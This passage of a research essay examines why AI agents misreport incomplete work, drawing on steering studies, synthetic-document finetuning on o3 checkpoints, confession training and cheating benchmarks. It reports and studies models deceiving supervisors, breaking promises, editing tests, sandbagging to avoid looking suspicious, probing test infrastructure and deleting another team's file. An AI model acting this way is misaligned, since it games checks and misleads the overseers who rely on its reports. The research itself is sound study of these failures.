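| Honest (48 runs) | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Across all 500 test runs, honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6%. Changing these states changed what the model did, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But 13 runs that would have been honest became deceptive.

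It also isn't clear what the states represent. Because every task had an obstacle, an honest report always meant admitting a problem. The direction $v$ could therefore stand for telling the truth, giving up sooner, or reporting problems whether or not there are any. Researchers could check this by steering the model on tasks that it completes successfully. The model should keep reporting its successes if $v$ stands for telling the truth, but start denying them if $v$ stands for reporting problems.

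Even if steering makes the model more truthful, it might do so only by getting the model to take the evidence into account. Xu and colleagues achieved a similar effect by sending the agent a message. When their probe flagged a run, the message told the agent that it was at risk of giving an unfaithful report and asked it to check its claims against the record. With a prompt that encouraged the agent not to give up, this cut the rate of unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 19.7% for one model and from 57.9% to 18.4% for another. If a reminder is enough, many of these agents may not have been checking. But the message also told the agent that something had flagged its work, and a model that was hiding a failure might well admit it once it expected to be caught.

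## Whether behavior follows beliefs about the grader

A model that recognizes its failure and still claims success may be trying to convince someone, or it may just be ending its work the way it always does. Researchers can tell these apart by changing what the model expects the claim to achieve. Someone who puts a bucket under a leaking roof to keep the floor dry will stop if they learn that the bucket has a hole or that a neighbor has fixed the roof, while someone who does it out of habit will carry on.

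### A test for intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a definition. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect, even though he knows it will happen.

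Leaving out some details about chance, the formal condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ is another policy it could have followed, and $U$ is how good the result is for the agent. The subscript means that the outcomes $Y$ stay as they would have been under $\pi$, even though the agent now follows $\hat\pi$. $Y$ must also be as small as possible, which is what keeps side effects out.

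Suppose an agent has reviewed half of a set of files and has to report to a manager. It values the manager believing the review is complete at 1, and giving an accurate report at 0.1. The manager believes a false claim of completion 90% of the time, and never thinks the review is complete after an honest report. The false claim is then worth 0.9 to the agent and the honest report 0.1, so it makes the false claim. Now suppose the manager has a 90% chance of believing the review is complete whatever the report says, perhaps because the manager relies on a project tracker. The false claim is still worth 0.9, but the honest report is now worth 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the agent would report honestly. The condition therefore holds, and the agent intended the manager to believe the false claim.

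Nobody can look up a language model's values like this, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version, in which the experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it and keeps to a policy only while that policy is strictly better than the alternative. An agent that did not value accuracy could violate the second condition. Once the manager's belief was fixed, it would find the two reports equally good and might go on making the false claim, so the behavioral test would miss its intention. A more sensitive experiment would penalize the agent for making the false claim.

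The test can also indicate intentions that the model doesn't have. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, but a more likely explanation is that the extra sentence alerted the model to what it was translating. Telling a model that its grader checks every file could have a similar side effect, by prompting it to look at the record before it writes its report. A good experiment therefore has to change what the model believes about the grader and as little else as possible.

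### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3, using *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and manuals written as though some claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on it, so o3 couldn't copy the behavior from them. The researchers didn't put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognize the test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

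Teaching a model one such belief isn't enough. If it learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using that style, it may have concluded that users like it too. The researchers saw this happen in early experiments. They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. One copy learned that the grader prefers style $f$ while another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses $f$, the measure is

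$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than it follows the users. A habit of using $f$ would appear equally in both copies and cancel out.

They applied this to four checkpoints of o3, which OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, three styles and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against every other authority. The gaps between the other authorities changed much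 less.

The growth was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on a set of longer programming exercises. In a test that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

### Broken promises and falsified reports

Quotation marks have nothing to do with honesty, so the researchers also wrote documents about agents that couldn't finish a task without breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewarded agents for finishing anyway and hiding the violation, while OpenAI's leadership wanted them to admit failure. The other version swapped these preferences.

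They then gave the models a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get access, a model had to promise its supervisor never to use the tool. It could keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

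The gap in rates between the two beliefs rose from 16 percentage points to 78. A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what would have given similar rates in both columns. When it believed that honesty was rewarded, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so reinforcement learning hadn't simply made the model less honest. It kept its promise more often even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

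Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so it may already have assumed this. But the comparison is imperfect because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length. The researchers suspect that this alone made the models more honest, since the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set than before.

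In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again the two beliefs made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one.

In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure, and then that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass. It went on, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

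Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who worked on the document experiments too, had found earlier that reasoning about graders was also becoming more common during this training run. Such reasoning alone is a poor measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final action targeted the grader in 39–42%.

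### Other explanations for the growing gap

Later checkpoints might simply remember the documents better. Every checkpoint could say who preferred what when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents in about 11% of the longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the coding tests, compared with 1% for the early one. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. This check is limited because, on those ten tests, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs.

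Longer reasoning didn't explain the growth either, since the growth also appeared among runs of similar length. Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints found it more believable that a grader would care about coding style than that a company's leadership would. When asked, the late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was about the same for every authority. The researchers treat this as weak evidence, because a model's opinion of a document it is reading may not show how much training on that document changed its beliefs.

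The researchers also checked the method against known answers by training separate copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to favor users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified which party each copy favored. On three other tests, it wrongly suggested that the copy trained to favor users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

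Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The evidence for growth comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method took a lot of adjustment to get working, so finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the setup was poor.

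This ambiguity affects a replication attempt from December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026). It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to show it. Either way, we can't yet assume the o3 result holds for reinforcement learning in general.

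### From a habit to an aim

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a general account of why training would make a model more sensitive to its grader when habits also score well. The paper, by the AI safety organization Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computing over more varied tasks, training will favor strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

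A much cruder calculation shows the logic. Take two strategies that score equally well on one kind of task. One is a trick that works only there, such as claiming that a long file review is complete. The other is to work out what the grader will accept and supply it. Practice on that kind of task strengthens both equally, so it doesn't change which is more common. Practice on other kinds strengthens only the general strategy. With $N$ rounds of training divided equally among $m$ kinds of task,

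$$\frac{\text{general strategy}}{\text{local trick}} = \frac{g_0}{t_0}\; b^{\,N - N/m}$$

where $g_0$ and $t_0$ are the starting shares and $b$ is the boost that the general strategy gets from each round of practice elsewhere.

Suppose the trick is 100 times as common as the general strategy at the start, there are 100 rounds, and $b$ is 1.1. With one kind of task, the trick stays 100 times as common. With two kinds, the 50 rounds on the other kind also boost the general strategy, which ends up slightly more common than the trick. With ten kinds, 90 rounds do this, and the general strategy ends up about 53 times as common. But if only half of the boost carries over between kinds of task, so that $b$ is 1.05, the trick remains slightly more common even with ten kinds. The argument therefore depends on how well thinking about the grader transfers from one task to another.

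*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to become dominant, but in this model enough variety can always make up for a low starting probability. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

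Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case with a harmless goal, from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, an AI player learned to run right. Researchers later put a coin directly in front of it, and it kept running to the end, so by the behavioral test it had never intended to get the coin. An AI player trained with coins in many places did change its route when the coin moved, so by the same test the more varied training had taught it to aim for the coin.

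For false reports, variety among graders would matter as much as variety among tasks. Suppose half of the graders accept every false claim of success, giving it 1, and give 0 for an honest report of failure. The other half catch every false claim, giving it 0, and give 0.5 for an honest report. On tasks it fails, a model that always claims success averages 0.5, and one that always admits failure averages 0.25. A model that works out which kind of grader it faces, and lies only to those that accept false claims, averages 0.75. Training would then reward the model for having accurate beliefs about its grader and acting on them. But if a few simple cues identified the grader, a model could score just as well with a few habits tied to those cues.

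The reasoning could start out as what Soubki and colleagues call a hitchhiker, spreading because it happens to accompany high-scoring work. It could later become a strategy that guides the model's choices.

Two models that Redwood Research had trained independently provide some evidence that models can move from learning particular tricks to pursuing a general aim. Both earned reward when their code passed a set of tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much more each model followed the grader's preference on one coding style than the preferences of the three other authorities, on average. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points and 15. Redwood's researchers had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.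 The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them can't explain why the models also changed how they wrote loops.

### Pleasing a grader and deceiving someone

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training and OpenAI never released them in that form, which gives people a reason to doubt that released models have such an aim. Later training may have weakened the tendency. It may also have taught the model when not to show it. The researchers worry that training a reward-seeking model against misbehavior may only teach it more about what developers reward.

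Models from other training runs also show signs of tracking their graders. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Højmark and colleagues cite, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal states found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5's internal states differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its reward fell. This is close to represented intent, but the state concerns the grader rather than a false belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their work, notes that these findings show awareness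 of graders but don't directly measure reward-seeking.

The documents may also have worked by association. After reading thousands of pages linking automatic graders with finished tasks, a model might tend to finish any task that looks automatically graded, without doing so for the sake of a reward. Using two copies with opposite stories doesn't fully exclude this, because coding tasks may be more closely associated with graders than with company leaders. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but they haven't run that experiment. Another test would be to convince the model that nobody will grade a particular task. If the model had been following the grader to get a high score, it should then stop, whereas the effect of an association should persist.

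A model can want to please the grader without wanting to deceive. In the experiment with promises, the same disposition led the late checkpoint to break its word 87% of the time, but to keep it 91% of the time when it thought the grader valued honesty. The measure doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, as some of Redwood Research's fitness-seekers would.

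But deceiving someone can be a means to pleasing the grader. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that intends a result also intends the steps it takes to get there. So a model that wants a high score, and believes it will get one only if the judge thinks the work is finished, intends the judge to think so. The promise was such a step, because the supervisor gave access to the tool only after the model promised not to use it. A model that planned from the start to use the tool needed the supervisor to believe something false. The percentages don't show how often the model planned this in advance rather than promising sincerely and then giving in, but the transcript in which it called its plan deception shows that it sometimes planned ahead.

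A case from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview shows even more clearly a model's concern for what a checker would think. After gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, the model submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of making work look as good as possible would have led it to submit the perfect solution.

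None of this tests the false completion reports that Greenblatt saw. In the coding task, the o3 checkpoints broke a promise so that they could finish the work, whereas his models left work unfinished and described it misleadingly. Researchers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of a model that its grader checks every claim of completion against the files, and another copy that its grader reads only the summary. They would then give both copies a review too long to finish. The training would have to avoid making the first copy more careful in general. If both copies overclaimed equally often, this would suggest that overclaiming is a habit that doesn't depend on what the model believes about its grader.

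One commenter on Greenblatt's essay thinks he understated the case that the models have an aim when he attributed their behavior to subconscious drives. To the commenter, all the behavior in the essay looks like models trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. They might want the reward itself, which they can't get in ordinary use, or something like convincing-looking work. The o3 results make wanting reward more plausible than it was when Greenblatt wrote, at least for a model partway through training. They fit wanting convincing-looking work less well, because a model that mainly wanted its tasks to look finished would have had little reason to give up on so many of them once it learned that the grader preferred honesty.

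## What removes the bias, and what kind of failure that makes it

Developers have been trying to train their models out of falsely reporting success since at least 2025. How well this works is evidence about what causes the false reports, because a lack of skill, a narrow habit and a general motive should each respond differently to the same training.

| Explanation | Where false reports should decline | Where they should remain |
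|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Everywhere, as models become more capable | On tasks beyond the model's ability |
| Narrow habit | On the kinds of task where developers correct the scoring | On other tasks, in the same form as before |
| General motive | Wherever the model expects a grader to catch them | Wherever scoring is still weak, in new forms if necessary |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice because, under both, a correction works where developers apply it and false reports continue elsewhere. But if the bias is a motive rather than a habit, the model should also find new ways to act on it when a correction blocks the old ones.

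### More capable models

More skilled models fail less often, but they are no more honest about their failures. Of the three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested, Sol was probably the best reviewer, because it found the most planted defects in a separate experiment on delegation. In the main test, Sol read at least part of every file in 41% of its runs, compared with 22% for Luna and 18% for Terra. As a result, it gave misleading reports in fewer runs, 56 out of 100, compared with 75 for Luna and 74 for Terra. But when Sol left files unread, its reports were misleading 95% of the time, compared with 96% for Luna and 90% for Terra.

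Cheating doesn't simply fade as models become more skilled, either. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Sol also cheated more than any earlier model. So lack of skill helps explain why models fail, but not why their misreports favor success.

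### Rewarding admissions of failure

OpenAI blamed its own graders for o3's false claims about what it had done, because they had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that, to get a high reward in training, reasoning models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task". Smyth and colleagues describe the remedy as training on tasks that nobody could complete and rewarding the model for honestly admitting failure.

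Impossible tasks are useful here because they are easy to grade. The developer knows that every claim of success is false, so the false pass rate can be zero. By the break-even condition, any credit for admitting failure is then enough to favor honesty. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a task, admits failure in seven and claims success in one. If the grader gives 0 to all eight, the model learns nothing. If it gives 0.4 to each admission and 0 to the false claim, the false claim gets a push of about −2.6 and each admission about +0.4.

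OpenAI tested the result by removing the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In conversations typical of ordinary use, the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the remedy may not account for all of the improvement. It is suggestive, though, that the rate fell by about nine-tenths on obviously impossible questions and by only a little over half in ordinary use.

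The GPT-5.6 models came out after this remedy, and OverclaimBench tested them on long jobs that they could have finished. They claimed to have read everything in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews and misled the reader in some way in 93.6%. The figures for the three Claude models, calculated from the same data, are 65% and 73%. OpenAI's models were less likely to state the falsehood and more likely to leave the gap unmentioned. Training that penalizes false statements but not omissions would have this effect, though outsiders can't see whether OpenAI's training did that. OverclaimBench didn't include o3, so it can't show how much worse the GPT-5.6 models would have been without the remedy.

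The result does show that whatever OpenAI did about o3 wasn't enough for this kind of task. A model that has learned to say "this file doesn't exist" hasn't necessarily learned to say "I got through half of these and stopped", which requires it to report its own lack of effort rather than an obstacle in the task. Training that covers only the first kind of report could leave either a narrow habit or a general motive in place.

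### What it costs to pay for honesty

An obvious worry about paying for admissions is that models will stop trying. Take the pass rate of 0.95 for true successes from the worked example, along with the credit of 0.4 for an honest failure report. If a model has a chance $q$ of succeeding and reports honestly either way, trying earns it

$$0.95\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.55\,q$$

on average, while giving up at once earns 0.4. Trying is better by $0.55q$, which is positive for any task the model has some chance of completing. The credit therefore makes quitting attractive only if training also penalizes effort, and by more than $0.55q$.

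Some training probably penalizes effort. In his April essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that his models learned to stop early because of a penalty on length, or because attempts that ran past the context limit failed. Suppose a full attempt carries a penalty of 0.05. Without the credit, trying is the better choice if the chance of success is above about 5%, and with the credit the chance has to be above 9%. If the penalty is 0.2, those thresholds are 21% and 36%. The credit and the length penalty therefore strengthen each other's effect, so a developer who wants honest reports on hard tasks has a reason to keep the penalty on effort small.

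This calculation assumes that the model knows whether it succeeded. A model that can't tell has to choose between claiming success and admitting failure with the same $q$ it had before the attempt. With the worked example's grader, claiming success earns more on average than admitting failure only when $q$ is above 0.15. Below that, attempting the task earns no more than quitting, so quitting is better if effort reduces the reward at all. A stricter grader would raise this threshold, up to 0.42 if it passed no false claims.

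The model can remove the bias by checking its work. If a test reveals whether the attempt succeeded, the model can claim the successes and admit the failures, and so recover its $0.55q$. Greenblatt's models were reluctant to run that kind of test.

The credit needn't slow down learning on hard tasks, either. If one attempt in eight succeeds and the other seven honestly fail, the success gets a push of +2.6 whether the failures score 0 or 0.4, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. But if one of the seven failures is a false claim that the grader catches, then with the credit it gets a push of −1.7, while the honest failures get −0.1. Without the credit, all seven would get −0.4.

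### Scoring steps

Developers could score the steps of an attempt instead of rewarding admissions, so that a false statement doesn't get credit for good work elsewhere. Smyth and colleagues distinguish between how much of the evidence the grader is given and how finely it assigns the score. WebRL, a method for training web agents, has a grader that evaluates the whole record of an attempt but returns a single score. AgentPRM gives feedback on individual steps. Smyth and colleagues discuss both but don't test how either affects false reports.

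The break-even condition suggests that step scoring alone would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a review has ten parts, and the agent does eight and fakes two. If a grader passes the whole attempt, the faked parts are reinforced as much as the real ones. If it scores each part separately, a faked part is reinforced only when the grader accepts it. But if the grader accepts 30% of faked parts and gives no reward for "I skipped this one", faking still earns more reward on average than admitting the skip, so training would still select for faking at each step. To prevent this, the grader has to check each part against something other than the agent's own account, such as the record of which files the agent opened.

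### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 to confess. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, part of the time training rewarded the model's answer as usual, for things like correctness, style and helpfulness. The rest of the time, the model answered and then had to say what it had done wrong. According to Briefly's *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat*, the confession lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. Its score depends only on honesty, so a model that gamed a test earns more reward by admitting it.

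The separation means that confessing doesn't reduce the model's reward, so training doesn't encourage it to give up early and there is no threshold to set. It also leaves the training pressure on the answer unchanged. Suppose an honest confession earns $h$. In the worked example, a false claim of success followed by an honest confession earns $0.30 + h$ on average, while an honest failure report followed by an honest confession earns $0 + h$. Both totals include $h$, so training still favors the false claim. A user who reads only the closing report would be no better off, unless learning to confess also makes the model's reports more honest.

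Even so, a truthful second channel would be valuable, because asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Successful confession training would be only weak evidence about a model's motives. A reward-seeker could mislead in its report and then confess, as long as training rewarded both. A model with only habits could do the same if it had learned to write reports one way and confessions another. Success would be evidence against the model wanting to hide its failures from everyone, since a model that wanted this would have a reason to resist the training. It would also show which failures the model can recognize, because a model can't honestly confess to a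 mistake it hasn't noticed.

### What survives a correction

Correcting the scoring may not be enough once a model has learned a shortcut. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, shortcuts spread from a capable model to others trained on its outputs. A developer could therefore score a new model's work perfectly and still give it the bias by training it on an older model's outputs. In several cases, a shortcut was also more persistent in a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than in one that had copied it. This is a reason to correct the scoring early, since doing so later may have less effect.

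Later training can also remove a problem from one setting and leave it in another. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks like those companies use in training, and also became misaligned in other ways. Standard safety training removed the wider misalignment in chat-like tests but not in tests where the model worked as an agent.

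That fits a set of habits tied to situations, but it also fits a motive that the model acts on only where it expects to get away with it. Cheating that changes form when blocked would be better evidence of a motive. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) looked for cheating by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three prompts. Models cheated 33.0% of the time under the ordinary prompt. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test's infrastructure.

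The shift looks like a model turning to probing after being told not to search the web. It could also have happened without any model switching, if the warning stopped most of the web searches but had less effect on probing, so that probing made up a larger share of the remaining cheating. To tell these apart, researchers would need to check whether the same model probed more often on the same task once it had been told not to search. An instruction also differs from a correction in training, since it tells the model what to do without changing its habits.

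OpenAI's tests also show new forms of deception appearing after the original remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* documentation reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, asked for unnecessary confirmations and used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, both of which OpenAI classes as deceptive. We would expect new behaviors like these if the models had a general motive. But each new model also trains on new tasks whose graders have new flaws, and each flaw can create a separate habit.

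A correction in training can even add to the problem it was meant to solve. After Opus 4.5 admitted to Greenblatt that it hadn't converted his program, he told it to delete the old functions and make everything use the new ones. It did only part of this and again didn't say so. He thinks one reason was that the existing tests called the old functions, and training had probably punished the model both for changing tests and for making them fail. Switching the tests to the new functions would also have made it more obvious if those didn't work. If he is right, a rule against changing tests, meant to prevent cheating, gave the model a reason to leave the work undone.

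### How far the rates have fallen

The newest models cheat much less than their predecessors, at least on some tests. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file another team was still using.

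| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for uncertainty of that size to explain, so cheating on this scale can't be an unavoidable result of training on outcomes.

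Some of the improvement shows up within a single line of models. On the same scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5.

These numbers are an early test of forecasts Greenblatt made in April. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar misbehavior would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where even experts often disagree.

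Eight months later, Gray Swan's figures make the first forecast look reasonable for OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't measure quite what he forecast. He meant tasks about as hard for the new models, and about as hard to check, as his were for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Gray Swan gives every model the same 25 scenarios, which may be getting easier for the best models. Its benchmark also measures cheating, and a model can leave work undone and misdescribe it without cheating by Gray Swan's definition. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of its Gray Swan runs, but falsely claimed a complete review in 36% of its runs on OverclaimBench. Of the twelve models tested on OverclaimBench, it was the least likely to mislead when its review was incomplete.

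Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix the versions of the problem that are easy to notice. A company can get good labels for the tasks it cares about most and train on those, but this may do little for work like open-ended safety research. His own workarounds also targeted particular problems, and his prompts and reviewers fixed about 80% of one and about 50% of another. But when a system regularly reviewed its own work and used the reviews to decide what to do next, separate reviewers seemed to judge that work less accurately. He suspects that optimizing for one reviewer's approval had also made the work more likely to get past others. If so, selection for apparent success can happen while agents are working, even without training.

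### Accident, incompetence or misalignment

People disagree about what to call a failure like this, and the labels matter because they suggest different fixes. Accidents suggest a need for extra checks, incompetence for more training, and misalignment for a change in what the model is trying to do.

Hägele and colleagues' division of error into bias and variance looks like a way to settle it. Accidents should scatter, while misalignment should push consistently toward the wrong outcome. But the answer depends on which part of the agent's behavior one measures. Imagine an agent that has to review 100 files. It skips anywhere from 0 to 40 of them, every number being equally likely, picks them at random, and always reports that it read all 100. Any given file has a 20% chance of being skipped, so the error in the reading is

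$$0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16$$

and variance makes up 80% of it. The report, meanwhile, overstates the number of files by 20 on average, with a variance of 140, so its error is

$$20^2 + 140 = 540$$

and bias makes up 74% of that. The same runs look like a mess if we measure the work and like a steady distortion if we measure the report.

A careless agent that overcounted as often as it undercounted could have the same squared error of 540 with no bias. Over ten reviews its mistakes would mostly cancel out, and the squared error of the average would fall to 54. For the agent that always claims 100, it would fall only to 414. But a reader who knew about that agent's bias could subtract 20 from each report and reduce the squared error for a single review to 140. No similar correction would help with the careless agent.

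The bias is an accident in the sense that the developers didn't want it, and OpenAI traced o3's false claims to a fault in its graders. But "accident" also suggests a one-off mishap, and these errors recur in the same direction for a reason that people can identify and partly correct. Similarly, a soccer referee whose wrong calls nearly all favor the home team has a bias that better eyesight might not fix, though he may be sincere.

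Incompetence explains some cases better than deception does. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model approved it after restating the bad step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. The model also reported that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have been recognizing a familiar argument instead of checking this one. That would be a failure of skill, but one that makes bad work look good. Greenblatt saw something similar when his models quietly relaxed the requirements of a hard task. He thinks they partly misunderstood the task and partly didn't check whether the easier version was acceptable, because they might have gotten away with that in training.

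Whether the bias is misalignment depends on what the word means. Greenblatt doesn't think current models have a coherent hidden goal, but he calls them misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense", meaning that they don't do what they're supposed to do. A consistent habit of overstating success fits that definition. He says many people at AI companies consider the models well aligned because they are genuinely trying to follow instructions. A model with a motivated bias could be genuinely trying and still misreport its work, so the disagreement may be more about the word than about the models. Greenblatt isn't sure whether the failures he lists are misalignment or innocent mistakes that more capable models would stop making.

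A low rate of cheating also doesn't show whether a model has a motive to cheat. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that rarely cheating isn't the same as being aligned, but maintained that GPT-6 Astra was "in some real sense" more aligned than Sol. Both points can be true, because a model that has lost many bad habits behaves better than one that still has them, whether or not either has a motive to cheat.

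Greenblatt guesses that very capable models will produce work that looks good but isn't, in areas where people can't easily check it. He says the cause could turn out to be mostly lack of ability or mostly misalignment. The models may not detect that their work is poor. He thinks the problem could last as long as such work remains hard to grade, even as models become more capable.
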